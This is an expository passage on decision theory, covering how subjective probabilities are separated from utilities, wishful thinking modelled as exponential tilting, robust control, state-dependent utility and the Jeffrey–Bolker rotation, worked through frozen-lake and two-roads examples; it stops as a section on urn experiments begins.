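# Departures from Bayesian reasoning and the separation of probability from utility

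## Probability, utility and approximate Bayesian reasoning

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain about the results of its actions. Its standard form, Bayesian decision theory, describes the agent with two sets of numbers. Subjective probabilities, from 0 to 1, measure how strongly the agent believes each thing that might be true, and utilities measure how much it wants each outcome. The probabilities should depend on the evidence, not on the utilities. Real agents, human and artificial, fit this description only roughly. Some update their beliefs badly, and others come to believe what they would like to be true. An observer often cannot tell whether an odd choice came from an odd belief or an odd desire.

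Take an agent at the edge of a frozen lake, with something it wants on the far side. At first it thinks the ice as likely to hold as to break. Then it notices footprints leading across. Suppose that footprints turn up on 60 percent of lakes with sound ice and on 15 percent of lakes with thin ice. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

P(holds | footprints) = P(holds) × P(footprints | holds) / P(footprints) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 0.8

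The same calculation is easier in odds. The agent starts with odds of 1 to 1 that the ice is sound. The footprints are four times as likely on sound ice as on thin ice, so the agent's odds become 4 to 1. Bayesian updating means changing probabilities in this way when evidence arrives.

Crossing has a utility of +10 for the agent if the ice holds and −50 if it breaks, and staying put has a utility of 0. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For crossing, this is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = −2, so the agent stays. Crossing would have a higher expected utility than staying only if the probability of the ice holding were above 5/6, or about 0.83.

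### Separating belief from desire

The simplest reason for keeping probabilities separate from utilities is that expected utility multiplies them. If a wish influences the probability, it counts twice, once in the belief and again in the utility. A practical reason is that different people may use the same probability for different purposes. The 0.8 matters to the walker, to a neighbour who would like the walker to stay at home, and to the rescue service. If each party's hopes changed the number, none of them could use another's estimate.

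The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey approached the separation as a problem of measurement. In his essay *Truth and Probability* (1926), he asked what it means to believe something to a certain degree. He thought feelings were a poor guide, since "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted". That leaves choices, and every choice depends on both belief and desire. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, reconstructs how Ramsey separated the two.

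He began with a proposition the agent does not care about for its own sake, which he called ethically neutral. A coin landing heads will roughly do. Suppose the agent prefers sun to snow, but has no preference between "sun if heads, snow if tails" and "snow if heads, sun if tails". Then its probability for heads must be one half, and nobody has had to measure a utility to find that out. The coin next serves to build a scale of utility: an outcome that the agent values exactly as much as a coin toss between two others lies midway between them, and repeated halving fills in the scale. With utilities in hand, any other probability can be read off from a single indifference. If the agent values a sure outcome Z exactly as much as "X if P, Y if not P", then

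probability of P = (utility of Z − utility of Y) / (utility of X − utility of Y)

If an agent at the lake values crossing exactly as much as a sure outcome worth −2, it assigns a probability of (−2 + 50) / (10 + 50) = 0.8 to the ice holding.

Ramsey saw that the last step works only if the ratio is the same for every choice of X and Y. Measuring belief therefore requires the same separation of belief from desire, so the probability that the ice will hold must not depend on the prizes at stake. The method also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and Bradley notes that Ramsey did little to justify this. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a 1929 postscript, Ramsey gave up the psychological reading of subjective probability and treated it as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

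In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage separated probability from utility by assigning probabilities to states, which are the ways the world might be, and utilities to consequences, which are what the agent ends up with. An act assigns a consequence to each state. Hansen and Sargent (2023), in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, describe a similar approach by Anscombe and Aumann. Choices among lotteries with known odds, like roulette wheels, first determine the utilities, and choices among bets with unknown odds, like horse races, then determine the subjective probabilities. Both approaches require a consequence to be worth the same in every state. Otherwise, the same preferences can fit several pairs of probabilities and utilities.

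### Acting towards a goal, and reasoning on a budget

None of this requires an agent to represent probabilities or utilities explicitly. Behaviour is goal-directed, in the sense used here, if one can predict it well by supposing that the agent pursues a goal in light of its beliefs. A leaf blowing across a lake is not goal-directed, because supposing that it wants to reach the other side does not help to predict where it goes. A walker who crosses by the bridge if there is one, tests the ice if there is not, and turns back when it cracks is goal-directed, even if he does all of this out of habit. *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, makes a similar point about maximising expected utility, which concerns the acts an agent chooses and leaves open the process that produces them. The agent's beliefs can also be wrong, so a walker who drowns because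 he was overconfident about the ice was still pursuing the goal of crossing the lake.

No real agent can do exact Bayesian reasoning because it takes too much computation. *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of an agent with opinions on only 50 independent yes-or-no matters, which has about 1.1 quadrillion possible combinations to assign probabilities to. New evidence can change every one of those probabilities. Simplifying assumptions, such as that tomorrow's state depends only on today's, reduce the computation, but usually not enough. Real agents are therefore left with approximate Bayesian reasoning, which uses less computation to get results close to those of Bayes' rule.

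One such procedure is sampling. The agent draws imaginary cases in proportion to how probable they are and counts the outcomes, instead of computing a probability. With ten draws on the lake, it will cross whenever the ice holds in nine or ten of them, which happens 38 percent of the time, although it ought to stay. A hundred draws reduce this error rate to about 19 percent, and a thousand to under 1 percent. Sampling can also make the agent stay when it should cross. On ice that holds with probability 0.87, where crossing is the right choice, an agent using ten draws stays ashore 38 percent of the time.

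Variational methods turn updating into a search. They rest on the fact that the exact Bayesian answer is the distribution q that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

(average under q of the log-likelihood of the evidence) − (divergence of q from the prior)

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability of the evidence given a state, and the divergence measures how far q is from the probabilities the agent started with. Searching over all distributions gives the same result as Bayes' rule. A variational method searches only a manageable family, such as bell curves, and selects the best member. This can leave a lasting bias. If every member of the family treats two related matters as independent, the result will omit the connection between them and will often be too confident.

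An approximation gets closer to the Bayesian answer as the agent does more computation, through more draws or a wider family of distributions, whereas a systematic departure leads to a different answer however long the agent computes. Suppose that in early December only 20 percent of lakes would hold. Footprints should then raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.5. Someone who ignores the base rate and relies on the footprints alone arrives at 0.8, and would still arrive at 0.8 after a year of thinking. *Bounded Rationality* lists neglect of base rates among the mistakes people often make, along with ignoring evidence that contradicts their opinions. The distinction is less clear in practice, because an agent that can only ever use one narrow family of distributions has, in effect, a systematic departure.

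Sampling noise and neglect of the base rate are both value-neutral errors, meaning that their size and direction do not generally depend on what the agent wants. One exception is that a sensible agent will take more draws when more is at stake, which reduces sampling noise but does not push the estimate towards the answer the agent prefers. Wishful thinking, which means believing something more strongly because one wants it to be true, is not value-neutral.

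### Exponential tilting

The economists Caplin and Leahy (2019), in *Wishful Thinking*, treat belief as something an agent chooses, at a price. Their agent enjoys looking forward to good outcomes, and so gains from a rosy view. But rosy views get harder to hold the more plainly experience contradicts them. Write p(s) for the probability that the evidence supports for state s, q(s) for the probability the agent comes to hold, and u(s) for the utility of the act under consideration in that state. The agent picks q to maximise

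Σ q(s) u(s) − (1/β) Σ q(s) ln[q(s)/p(s)]

The first sum is expected utility as the agent sees it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, which is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ in ways that evidence would easily expose. A large β makes the penalty for self-deception small, and as β approaches 0 the penalty becomes too large for any distortion to be worthwhile.

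To solve the problem, one differentiates with respect to each q(s), with a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to 1:

u(s) − (1/β)(ln[q(s)/p(s)] + 1) − λ = 0

The logarithm of q(s)/p(s) therefore equals βu(s) plus a constant that is the same for every state, and so

q(s) = p(s) exp(βu(s)) / Σ p(s′) exp(βu(s′))

This is exponential tilting, which multiplies each probability by exp(β × utility) and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Because the divergence is convex in q, the solution is the only maximum.

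In the lake example, suppose β is only 0.01. Its effect depends on β times the gap in utility between the two outcomes, which is 0.01 × 60 = 0.6. The odds that the ice holds rise from 4:1 to 4 × e^0.6, or about 7.3:1, which is a probability of about 0.88. Expected utility becomes 0.88 × 10 − 0.12 × 50, or about +2.8, so the agent crosses.

The wish has changed the odds as much as a second piece of evidence would if it turned up 1.82 times as often on sound ice as on thin. Mayraz (2011), in *Priors and Desires*, shows that this holds in general. The tilting formula is Bayes' rule with β × utility in place of the log-likelihood of evidence, as if the agent believed that nature had arranged things in its favour. Comparing the quantity that Caplin and Leahy's agent maximises with the objective used in variational methods shows the same substitution.

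Mayraz derives the formula from four conditions on how beliefs may depend on stakes, without assuming that anyone chooses a belief. Stakes don't affect which events are possible. Changing the payoff in one event doesn't change the relative probabilities of the others. Adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change beliefs, and small changes in payoff have small effects. When at least three events are possible, exponential tilting is the only rule that meets all four conditions. Someone who doubts that people choose their beliefs can therefore still accept the formula.

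But the two accounts differ about who crosses. In Caplin and Leahy's model, the belief depends on the act under consideration, so just considering the crossing raises the agent's probability that the ice will hold. In Mayraz's model, it depends on the stakes the agent already has. A passer-by with no stake yet in the ice would keep the probability at 0.8 and stay, while someone who will lose a house on the far side if the ice fails would already be inclined to think it sound.

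The shift is largest where the facts are least settled. With the lake's payoffs, a probability of 0.43 that the ice holds becomes about 0.58, while 0.99 becomes only about 0.994. A probability of 0 stays at 0, or as Caplin and Leahy put it, wishful thinking is not magical thinking. Whether 0 stays at 0 depends on how one measures the cost of distortion. In *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking*, Burgh and Melo (2023) allow a wide class of divergences and find that beliefs shift towards the better outcomes under all of them, though the form of the shift varies. If the cost is based on squared differences, with the same weight of 100, the lake agent's probability that the ice holds becomes 0.85, compared with 0.88 under exponential tilting. If the weight falls to 24 or below, the agent assigns zero probability to the ice breaking, which exponential tilting never allows at any finite β.

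### One crossing, two explanations

Suppose an observer knows that the evidence supports a probability of 0.8 that the ice will hold, and sees the agent walk out onto it. The agent may be thinking wishfully, but a second agent that believes 0.8 and minds falling in less would do the same. If the second agent rates falling in at about −26, crossing is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 26 = +2.8 to it, the same value that the wishful agent arrives at. The same behaviour therefore fits several different pairs of probabilities and utilities, which is known as the identification problem.

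Watching the agent at more lakes may not reveal whether it has wishful beliefs or different utilities. An agent that has correct beliefs and assigns falling in a utility of −27.4 will cross the same ice as the wishful agent. Both cross when the probability that the ice holds is above 0.73. Each term in an expected utility is a probability multiplied by a utility, so the factor exp(βu) can be attached to either without changing the result.

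It gets worse for an agent that counts the cost of its self-deception when it compares acts, as Caplin and Leahy's does. The value of an act, once the agent has settled on its best belief, is then

(1/β) ln Σ p(s) exp(βu(s))

which comes to about +0.54 for crossing, against 0 for staying. But ranking acts by this formula is the same as ranking them by ordinary expected utility, with the correct probabilities p and with exp(βu) in place of u. Caplin and Leahy note the consequence, that the agent's choices match those of someone with distorted utility. Ramsey's procedure would not catch the deception either. Applied to this agent's choices, it would return a probability of 0.8, the one the evidence supports and the agent does not hold, and would put the whole distortion into the utility scale.

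The distorted utility looks like a taste for risk. Burgh and Melo show this most clearly with the squared-difference cost, under which an act is worth its ordinary expected utility plus a bonus proportional to the variance, as long as the agent rules nothing out. Financial economists face the reverse problem. Investors demand extra return for holding risky assets, which could be because they dislike risk or because they are too pessimistic about the odds. QuantEcon's *Risk Aversion or Mistaken Beliefs?* shows that in a standard pricing model, a risk-averse investor with correct beliefs and a risk-neutral investor with suitably mistaken ones produce identical prices. Telling them apart requires more data, such as surveys of forecasters' expectations, or more theory.

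The obvious remedy is to ask agents for their probabilities, and Caplin and Leahy suggest combining data on choices with data on beliefs. A walker who says "0.88" before setting out provides evidence about its beliefs beyond the choice itself. But the probability an agent states may differ from the one that guides its acts, and Ramsey refused to rely on such reports largely for this reason. The main question seems to be how far to trust them, because in cases like the cost-counting wishful thinker, only they separate the two explanations.

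### Pessimism on purpose

The formula also allows β to be negative. At β = −0.01, the lake agent acts as if the ice would hold with probability 0.69, and the expected utility of crossing falls to about −8.8. Mayraz interprets a negative β as a pessimistic temperament. It is used as a precaution in robust control, a branch of decision theory that Hansen and Sargent brought into economics.

Their decision maker has a model of the world and suspects that the model is slightly wrong. It therefore judges each act by how the act would fare if a hostile opponent could alter the probabilities, at a price that rises with the size of the alteration. Formally, it takes the minimum over q of

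Σ q(s) u(s) + (1/|β|) Σ q(s) ln[q(s)/p(s)]

and then chooses the act for which this minimum is highest. The worst-case q is exponential tilting with the sign of β reversed. For crossing, the minimum is about −5.2, which is the −8.8 with the opponent's costs added back. QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* gives a tidy picture for the case where utility follows a bell curve: the tilt moves the whole curve downwards without changing its width, and the agent's valuation lies halfway between the old mean and the worst-case mean.

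The precaution changes nothing on the original lake, where the agent would have stayed ashore anyway, but it can matter when the ice is more likely to hold. If the probability of holding is 0.85, crossing has an expected utility of +1 and an ordinary agent crosses, while the robust agent requires a probability of about 0.87. Hansen and Sargent also distinguish doubt about the prior, here the assumption that half of all lakes would hold, from doubt about the likelihoods, here the claim that footprints are four times as common on sound ice as on thin.

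Unlike a pessimist, the agent need not believe the 0.69. If asked for its best estimate, it could honestly answer 0.8 and add that it does not like to risk its life on best estimates. Caplin and Leahy compare the two signs of β as accounts of how people behave. They think optimism fits entrepreneurs better and robustness fits much of asset pricing, and they leave open what determines which applies.

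### Three questions for every case

We need three separate questions to distinguish the agents on the shore. Is the updating wrong? If so, does utility cause the error? Can an observer tell? The table gives the answers to the first two for the original lake, where the evidence supports 0.8.

| Agent | Probability behind the choice | Crosses? | Is the updating wrong? | Does utility cause the error? |
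|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian, falling in at −50 | 0.80 | No | No | No error |
| Exact Bayesian, falling in at −26 | 0.80 | Yes | No | No error |
| Sampler with ten draws | Usually between 0.6 and 1 | 38 percent of the time | Only by chance error | No |
| Wishful thinker, β = 0.01 | 0.88 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robust controller, β = −0.01 | 0.69 | No | No, its estimate is still 0.80 | No error, though utility sets the 0.69 |

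The answers do not correspond to which systems succeed. The sampler that crosses has made a sampling error, and the one that stays may have succeeded by luck. The robust controller has updated correctly, even though it uses the number furthest from the evidence.

Utility causes an error if changing the stakes would change the error while the evidence stayed the same. If the prize on the far side rises from 10 to 40, the wishful thinker's probability rises from 0.88 to about 0.91, while the sampler's estimates still scatter around 0.8. Knox and Inkster ran a version of this test at a racetrack in 1968, comparing bettors who were about to place a bet with bettors who had just placed one. The test requires access to the belief itself. Observing only whether the agent crosses is not enough, because a larger prize makes every agent more willing to cross, including an exact Bayesian.

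## Preferences that fit more than one pair of probabilities and utilities

In the frozen lake example, the identification problem arose because one of the walkers might have been deceiving itself. The same problem can arise with an agent that updates perfectly and always chooses consistently, because even a complete list of its preferences may fit many pairs of probabilities and utilities. The number of pairs that fit depends on what the observer can ask the agent to compare.

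### When a dollar is worth less in one state than in another

Savage proved that if an agent's preferences between acts satisfy his axioms, the agent ranks acts by expected utility, with a single probability for each event. These probabilities are unique only if we also assume that a consequence has the same utility in every state, which the axioms do not require. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, calls this assumption a convention because no choice the agent makes could refute it.

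Because expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities, an observer can multiply the probability of each state s by any positive number k(s), divide every utility in that state by the same k(s), and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1:

p′(s) = p(s) k(s) / Σ p(t) k(t)

u′(x, s) = u(x, s) / k(s)

This divides the expected utility of every act by the same constant, Σ p(t) k(t), so the ranking of acts stays as it was.

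The best-known example goes back to Aumann's *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987), which Jacques Drèze published as an appendix to one of his essays. Baccelli (2015) develops four versions of it in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*. In the example, Mr Smith is a surgeon whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. She wants his professional opinion of her chances and asks a decision theorist to discover it by offering him bets.

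Suppose Mr Smith thinks success and failure equally likely. If his wife lives, each dollar is worth one unit of utility to him. If she dies, he will carry on but enjoy everything less, and a dollar will be worth half a unit. He is then indifferent between a ticket that pays $50 if the operation succeeds and a ticket that pays $100 if it fails, because each has an expected utility of 25. A decision theorist who assumes that money is worth the same to him either way must conclude that he thinks success twice as likely as failure. The theorist would therefore tell Mrs Smith that her husband puts the chance of success at two in three, when he actually puts it at one in two, and more bets of this kind would not correct the mistake. In the formula, the theorist has applied k = 1 to success and k = 1/2 to failure.

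Savage's axioms rule out two of Baccelli's four husbands. One would become more cautious if his wife died, so that x dollars would then be worth only √x to him. Suppose he gives a probability of 0.1 to an unusually quick success and 0.5 to failure, in which case she dies. For a prize of $100 he would rather bet on the quick success (0.1 × 100 = 10, against 0.5 × √100 = 5), but for a prize of $9 he would rather bet on failure (0.5 × √9 = 1.5, against 0.1 × 9 = 0.9). Savage's fourth axiom forbids reversals like this. The other husband would become ascetic if his wife died and regard money as a burden. He would rather bet on something impossible than on her death, because the impossible bet never pays, and this preference violates the third axiom.

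The downhearted husband, for whom money would lose half its value if his wife died, satisfies every axiom. So does a more devastated husband, for whom it would lose all its value. This second husband sees no point in betting on failure, so Savage's method assigns failure a probability of 0, even though he thinks it is as likely as success.

Savage answered Aumann by describing the consequences more fully. Mr Smith would receive either "$50 and the operation has failed" or "$50 and the operation has succeeded", and each could have its own utility. As Baccelli notes, Savage's theory would then require preferences over impossible acts, such as one that delivers "$50 and the operation has succeeded" in states where the operation fails. The redescription would also remove every case of state-dependent utility, including the ordinary ones in insurance, where economists commonly assume that people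 value money differently in sickness and in health.

In 1990 Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed that the problem arises with currencies as well as with tragedies. In a small version of their example, a dollar will be worth either 100 yen or 150 yen next month, and a trader is indifferent between receiving one dollar in the first case and one dollar in the second. If a dollar has the same utility in both cases, the trader thinks them equally likely. But the trader must also be indifferent between 100 yen in the first case and 150 yen in the second, which are each worth a dollar. If a yen has the same utility in both cases, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The preferences look regular in either currency, and they give no reason to treat one rather than the other as the fixed measure of value.

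### Recovering the probabilities

In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler stay within Savage's framework and accept that probabilities are not unique if utility can vary with events. They give an economic reason for choosing one distribution. Others propose collecting more data.

Edi Karni and David Schmeidler also devised a method that uses hypothetical preferences, which Baccelli defends. The observer asks Mr Smith to compare lotteries over pairs of a sum of money and a result of the operation. One lottery gives an even chance of "$50 and she lives" and "$0 and she dies", and another gives an even chance of "$0 and she lives" and "$100 and she dies". Because the odds are stated, Mr Smith's own opinion of the operation plays no part in the comparison. The downhearted Mr Smith is indifferent, which reveals that money loses half its value for him if she dies.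 He was also indifferent between real bets that paid $50 on success and $100 on failure. Since those prizes are worth the same to him, he must consider success and failure equally likely.

The method also works for the cautious and the ascetic husbands. It cannot find the devastated husband's probability, but it can show that his refusal to bet on failure comes from what he wants rather than what he believes. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) finds a more general failure in a variant by Karni, Schmeidler and Vind. That variant relies on an arbitrarily chosen auxiliary probability and does not guarantee a unique answer, whereas the Karni–Schmeidler system does.

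The drawback is that these preferences are not choices. The even-odds comparison concerns what Mr Smith would choose if he believed the stated odds, and he may not believe them. The full theory also compares lotteries that give the operation different chances of success, and nobody could offer him that choice, because a person acts on one set of beliefs at a time. So the observer has to rely on what he says he prefers, which the betting method was meant to avoid. Baccelli thinks any complete solution must go beyond choices in this way.

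Drèze and Karni try to avoid this ambiguity by considering agents who can influence the events they bet on. Drèze's example is an archer who will receive $100 if he misses a target and may therefore miss on purpose. In Drèze's theory, an agent who strictly prefers to learn the result of a lottery before the state becomes known probably expects to use the information to influence the state. The theory represents such an agent as choosing among a set of probability distributions as well as among bets.

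Karni makes the influence explicit. His agent might be a patient who can change his diet, see a cholesterol test result first, and buy insurance that pays different amounts in different states of health. Some policies would compensate the patient exactly for being ill, leaving him with the same utility in every state. With such a policy, he gains nothing from changing the odds of a heart attack, and the test result should make no difference to how he ranks the diets. An observer can therefore identify these policies from his choices alone. Two of them, one more generous than the other, differ by the same amount of utility in every state. Utility then can't be rescaled separately in each state, so the probabilities are unique.

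Karni also gives a practical reason to care which pair is right. An insurer may fit a client's present preferences perfectly with the wrong probabilities and utilities, then predict the wrong preferences once new information arrives. It could then offer a policy that the client accepts but that gives him the wrong incentives. Karni's approach doesn't help in Mrs Smith's case, though, because, as Baccelli points out, her husband cannot influence whether she survives, so there are no actions of his to observe.

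### Jeffrey's theory and the rotation

In *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, Broome (1990) doubts that anyone can draw Savage's division between states and consequences in principle. One of Savage's own examples of a consequence is a refreshing swim with friends. How much someone wants the swim depends on how likely they think it is to end in cramp, and how bad cramp is depends on how likely it is to end in drowning. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped the division in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In his theory, the agent compares propositions, such as "I go swimming" or "it rains tomorrow", by how welcome it would be to learn that they are true. The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the theory's axioms.

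Each proposition A has a probability P(A) and an expected utility V(A), which is the average utility of the ways in which A might be true. Their product is Q(A) = P(A) × V(A). If A and B cannot both be true, then

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B)

Q(A or B) = Q(A) + Q(B)

V(A or B) = [Q(A) + Q(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

An arrow from the origin can represent a proposition, with P as its horizontal coordinate and Q as its vertical one. The arrow's slope is V, and the agent prefers propositions with steeper arrows. Laying the arrows for A and B end to end gives the arrow for "A or B". Rotating all the arrows by the same small angle changes every P and every Q, but the arrows still add up in the same way and stay in the same order of steepness. The new horizontal coordinates, after rescaling, are another set of probabilities, and the new slopes are another set of utilities. Together they represent the same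 preferences.

Vladimir Nesov observed in 2009 that P and Q are on an equal footing in this sense and can be mixed. Scott Garrabrant found the picture with arrows, and Abram Demski named the turning of it the Jeffrey–Bolker rotation, since Jeffrey and Bolker had found something similar long before. Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, restates the theorem that says how much freedom there is. In Broome's version of the theorem, a second pair represents the same preferences if and only if

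P′ = cQ + dP and Q′ = aQ + bP

where ad − bc is positive, the new probabilities sum to 1, and every possible proposition has a positive new probability. A rotation followed by rescaling is the case of interest here. If c is 0, the probabilities stay the same and only the zero and the unit of utility change, as they may in any version of expected utility theory.

An observer can still learn much about an agent's probabilities from such preferences. Samet and Schmeidler (2022), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, explain how to find out which of two events the agent thinks likelier. In their example, Eve has sent a paper to a journal where either Alice or Bob will handle it. She cares only about whether the journal accepts it, rejects it or asks for a revision. Suppose "acceptance, or a revision under Alice" would be better news for her than "acceptance, or a revision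 under Bob". She prefers acceptance to a revision and finds the two revisions equally welcome, so she must think a revision under Bob is likelier than one under Alice.

The test compares only propositions that the agent wants equally, which have the same value V. The transformation multiplies each proposition's probability by cV + d, so it multiplies both probabilities in such a comparison by the same factor and leaves the result unchanged. It can change the relative probabilities of propositions with different values, so the agent's choices don't settle whether good outcomes are slightly more likely and matter slightly less, or the reverse.

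This resembles the exponential tilting of a wishful thinker, except that the utilities also change, which cancels the effect on choices. If the utility scale is set so that V averages 0 over everything that might happen, d equals 1 and the factor is 1 + cV, which is close to exp(cV) when c is small. An exponential curve meets a straight line in at most two points, so if outcomes have three or more different utilities, no change of utilities in Jeffrey's framework can exactly cancel an exponential tilt. Utilities that depend on the state, as Mr Smith's do, can cancel any positive factor.

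### Two roads, turned through 30 degrees

Demski illustrates the rotation with a traveller who can go left or right in one of two equally probable worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city (V = 1) and the right path to badlands full of bandits (V = −1). In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village (V = 0.5) and the left path to a swamp (V = −0.5). The traveller has not yet decided and thinks either path equally likely, so each combination of world and path has probability 0.25.

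A rotation through an angle θ gives

P′ = P cos θ − Q sin θ

Q′ = P sin θ + Q cos θ

For the golden city, P and Q are both 0.25. With θ = 30°, P′ is 0.217 − 0.125 = 0.092 and Q′ is 0.125 + 0.217 = 0.342, so the new utility is 0.342 / 0.092, or about 3.73. The four new probabilities sum to 0.866, and dividing 0.092 by this total gives about 0.106. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Event | Old probability | Old utility | New probability | New utility |
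|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, left path (golden city) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Left World, right path (badlands) | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Right World, right path (village) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |
| Right World, left path (swamp) | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Left path, in either world | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Right path, in either world | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.57 | 0.29 |

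The traveller goes left under both descriptions. In the second description, though, it is a pessimist, with good outcomes less probable than bad ones, and it has a stronger taste for the best outcome that makes up for the pessimism. The difference between the paths grows from 2 to 4 in Left World and from 1 to about 1.45 in Right World. (Demski gives 0.9 for the last figure, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic.)

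The new beliefs are also strange because the rotated traveller, unlike the original, treats its own choice of path as evidence about which world it is in. Each world still has a probability of one half, but the probability of Left World is about 0.25 given that the traveller goes left and about 0.69 given that it goes right.

The utilities of the best and worst outcomes limit how far the picture can turn. When utility averages 0, a counterclockwise rotation by θ multiplies the probability of an outcome with utility V by 1 − V tan θ, which stays positive as long as V is below 1/tan θ. At 30 degrees this limit is 1.73, so the golden city, with a utility of 1, keeps a positive probability. Its probability falls to 0 at 45 degrees and is negative beyond that. A clockwise rotation makes the traveller an optimist, and it is also limited to 45 degrees, where the probability of the badlands reaches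 0.

If utility has no upper limit, even the slightest counterclockwise turn would give some good enough prospect a negative probability. If it has no lower limit, even the slightest clockwise turn would do the same for some bad enough prospect. An agent whose utilities have no limit in either direction therefore has unique probabilities. But it is hard to say what such preferences would be like, which limits how much this result helps. Broome notes that utilities with no limit on one side need not involve anything extremely desirable, since a suitable transformation can make them bounded. He finds no intuitive account in Bolker or Jeffrey of what makes preferences unbounded on both sides.

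Broome still needs the condition to restore a theorem in Jeffrey's framework. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if individuals and society all follow expected utility theory, and society respects every unanimous preference, then social utility is a sum of individual utilities. This can fail in Jeffrey's framework, because there may be no permitted transformation that makes people's probabilities agree. Broome restores the result by assuming that everyone's preferences are unbounded in both directions and largely independent of everyone else's.

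### Probabilities from prices

People who trade in financial markets use probabilities with utilities folded into them every day. Suppose next year will bring a boom or a slump with equal probability, and an extra dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to investors in a slump, when they are poorer. Multiplying each probability by the value of a dollar in that state, and rescaling, gives the slump a probability of

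(0.5 × 1.5) / (0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.6

Economists call the adjusted probabilities the risk-neutral measure, because an investor who believed them and did not mind risk would find market prices fair. The adjustment is the same rescaling as in Mr Smith's case, with k as the value of an extra dollar.

If a boom and a slump are equally likely, a share that will be worth $120 in a boom and $80 in a slump will be worth $100 on average. But leaving interest aside, it sells for 0.4 × 120 + 0.6 × 80 = $96. A trader who sees that price can work out the weights 0.4 and 0.6 and use them to price other things. An option to buy the share for $100 pays $20 in a boom and nothing in a slump, so it should cost 0.4 × 20 = $8. The trader can check this without using probabilities. Buying half a share for $48, of which $40 is borrowed, also yields $20 in a boom and nothing in a slump after the loan is repaid,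 and it costs $8 of the trader's own money.

So the trader can price the option correctly without any opinion about how likely a slump really is. A pension fund planning for the next thirty years does need one, and if it used 0.6, it would expect three too many slumps.

### How inseparable are they?

Nesov concluded that there is nothing inherently "epistemic" about P, and that an agent's prior is part of its preferences, just as its values are. This seems right if an agent is only a set of preferences, but the people who object think an agent is more than that.

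The physicist E. T. Jaynes based probability on requirements for consistent reasoning, such as that two valid ways of reaching a conclusion should give it the same degree of belief. These requirements do not involve choices or utilities. On this view, the meaning of probability does not depend on what the agent wants, so it matters little that other pairs of probabilities and utilities would predict the same choices.

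Consistency alone cannot show which description is correct, because the rotated traveller's probabilities are also positive, sum to 1 and obey Bayes' rule. If the traveller learns that it is in Left World, both descriptions update in the usual way, and the left path is still the best choice under both. But Jaynes also required that equivalent states of knowledge receive equal probabilities. The traveller has no more evidence for the badlands than for the golden city, so 0.39 and 0.11 cannot both be reasonable beliefs for it. The rotated numbers therefore cannot describe what the traveller *should* believe, though an actual traveller might still believe them.

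An actual agent's probabilities are easier to identify if the agent learns from experience. If slumps come in half of all years, an investor who learns from the record will eventually assign a slump a probability near 0.5. Option prices will still imply 0.6, however many years pass, as long as a dollar is worth more in a slump. Anyone who knows the record and assumes that investors learn from it can therefore distinguish their belief from the probability implied by prices. A list of investors' preferences at one moment does not include this assumption about how they form beliefs.

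Giving the agent a richer set of choices also helps narrow down the probabilities and utilities, though no kind of choice settles them completely. Savage lets the agent compare acts that attach any outcome to any state, and he gives each state the same probability whichever act the agent chooses. In Demski's example this rules out every rotation, because any factor 1 + cV with nonzero c makes the path and the world depend on each other, but the freedom to rescale that misled Mrs Smith remains. A defender of Jeffrey can also object to the extra comparisons, some of which would require a coin toss to determine tomorrow's weather. Broome reports that Jeffrey considered avoiding such gambles his theory's main advantage.

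The independence of paths and worlds also affects how the agent decides. Suppose the left path were worth 0.9 in Left World and −0.8 in Right World, and the right path 0.1 in both. The traveller should go right, because the expected utility is 0.1 for the right path and 0.05 for the left. After the same 30-degree rotation, these become 0.72 and 0.65 if the traveller treats its choice as evidence about the world, so it still goes right. But many decision theorists think an agent should ignore such evidence when its choice cannot affect which world it is in. A traveller that followed this advice using the rotated numbers would give the worlds probabilities of 0.37 and 0.63 on either path, value the left path at 1.05, and take it. The two descriptions are therefore not equivalent for an agent that reasons about causes in this way. Broome accepts that Jeffrey's theory may give bad advice about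 what to do, but defends it as a theory of how good things are.

The test for wishful thinking, which is to change the stakes while keeping the evidence the same, also distinguishes the two descriptions. If the golden city lost half its appeal, the original description would still give each combination of world and path a probability of 0.25. In the rotated description, the probability of reaching the city would rise from 0.11 to 0.17, although the traveller has learned nothing. It is natural to prefer the description in which beliefs don't change, and that description is probably the right one for an agent that reasons well.

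This use of the test assumes that wishes do not influence beliefs. An observer who always looks for the probabilities that stay fixed may therefore conclude that a wishful thinker has accurate beliefs and unusual tastes.

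## Errors in updating in urn experiments

An observer can learn more from stated beliefs when there is a correct answer to compare them with and the agent has no reason to hope for one answer over another. Psychologists have arranged this since the 1960s with urns of coloured balls. The experimenter shows a person two urns, one with 70 percent red balls and 30 percent blue, the other with the reverse. The experimenter tosses a coin to choose an urn and draws balls from it, putting each one back before the next draw. The person then states the probability that the balls come from the mostly red urn.

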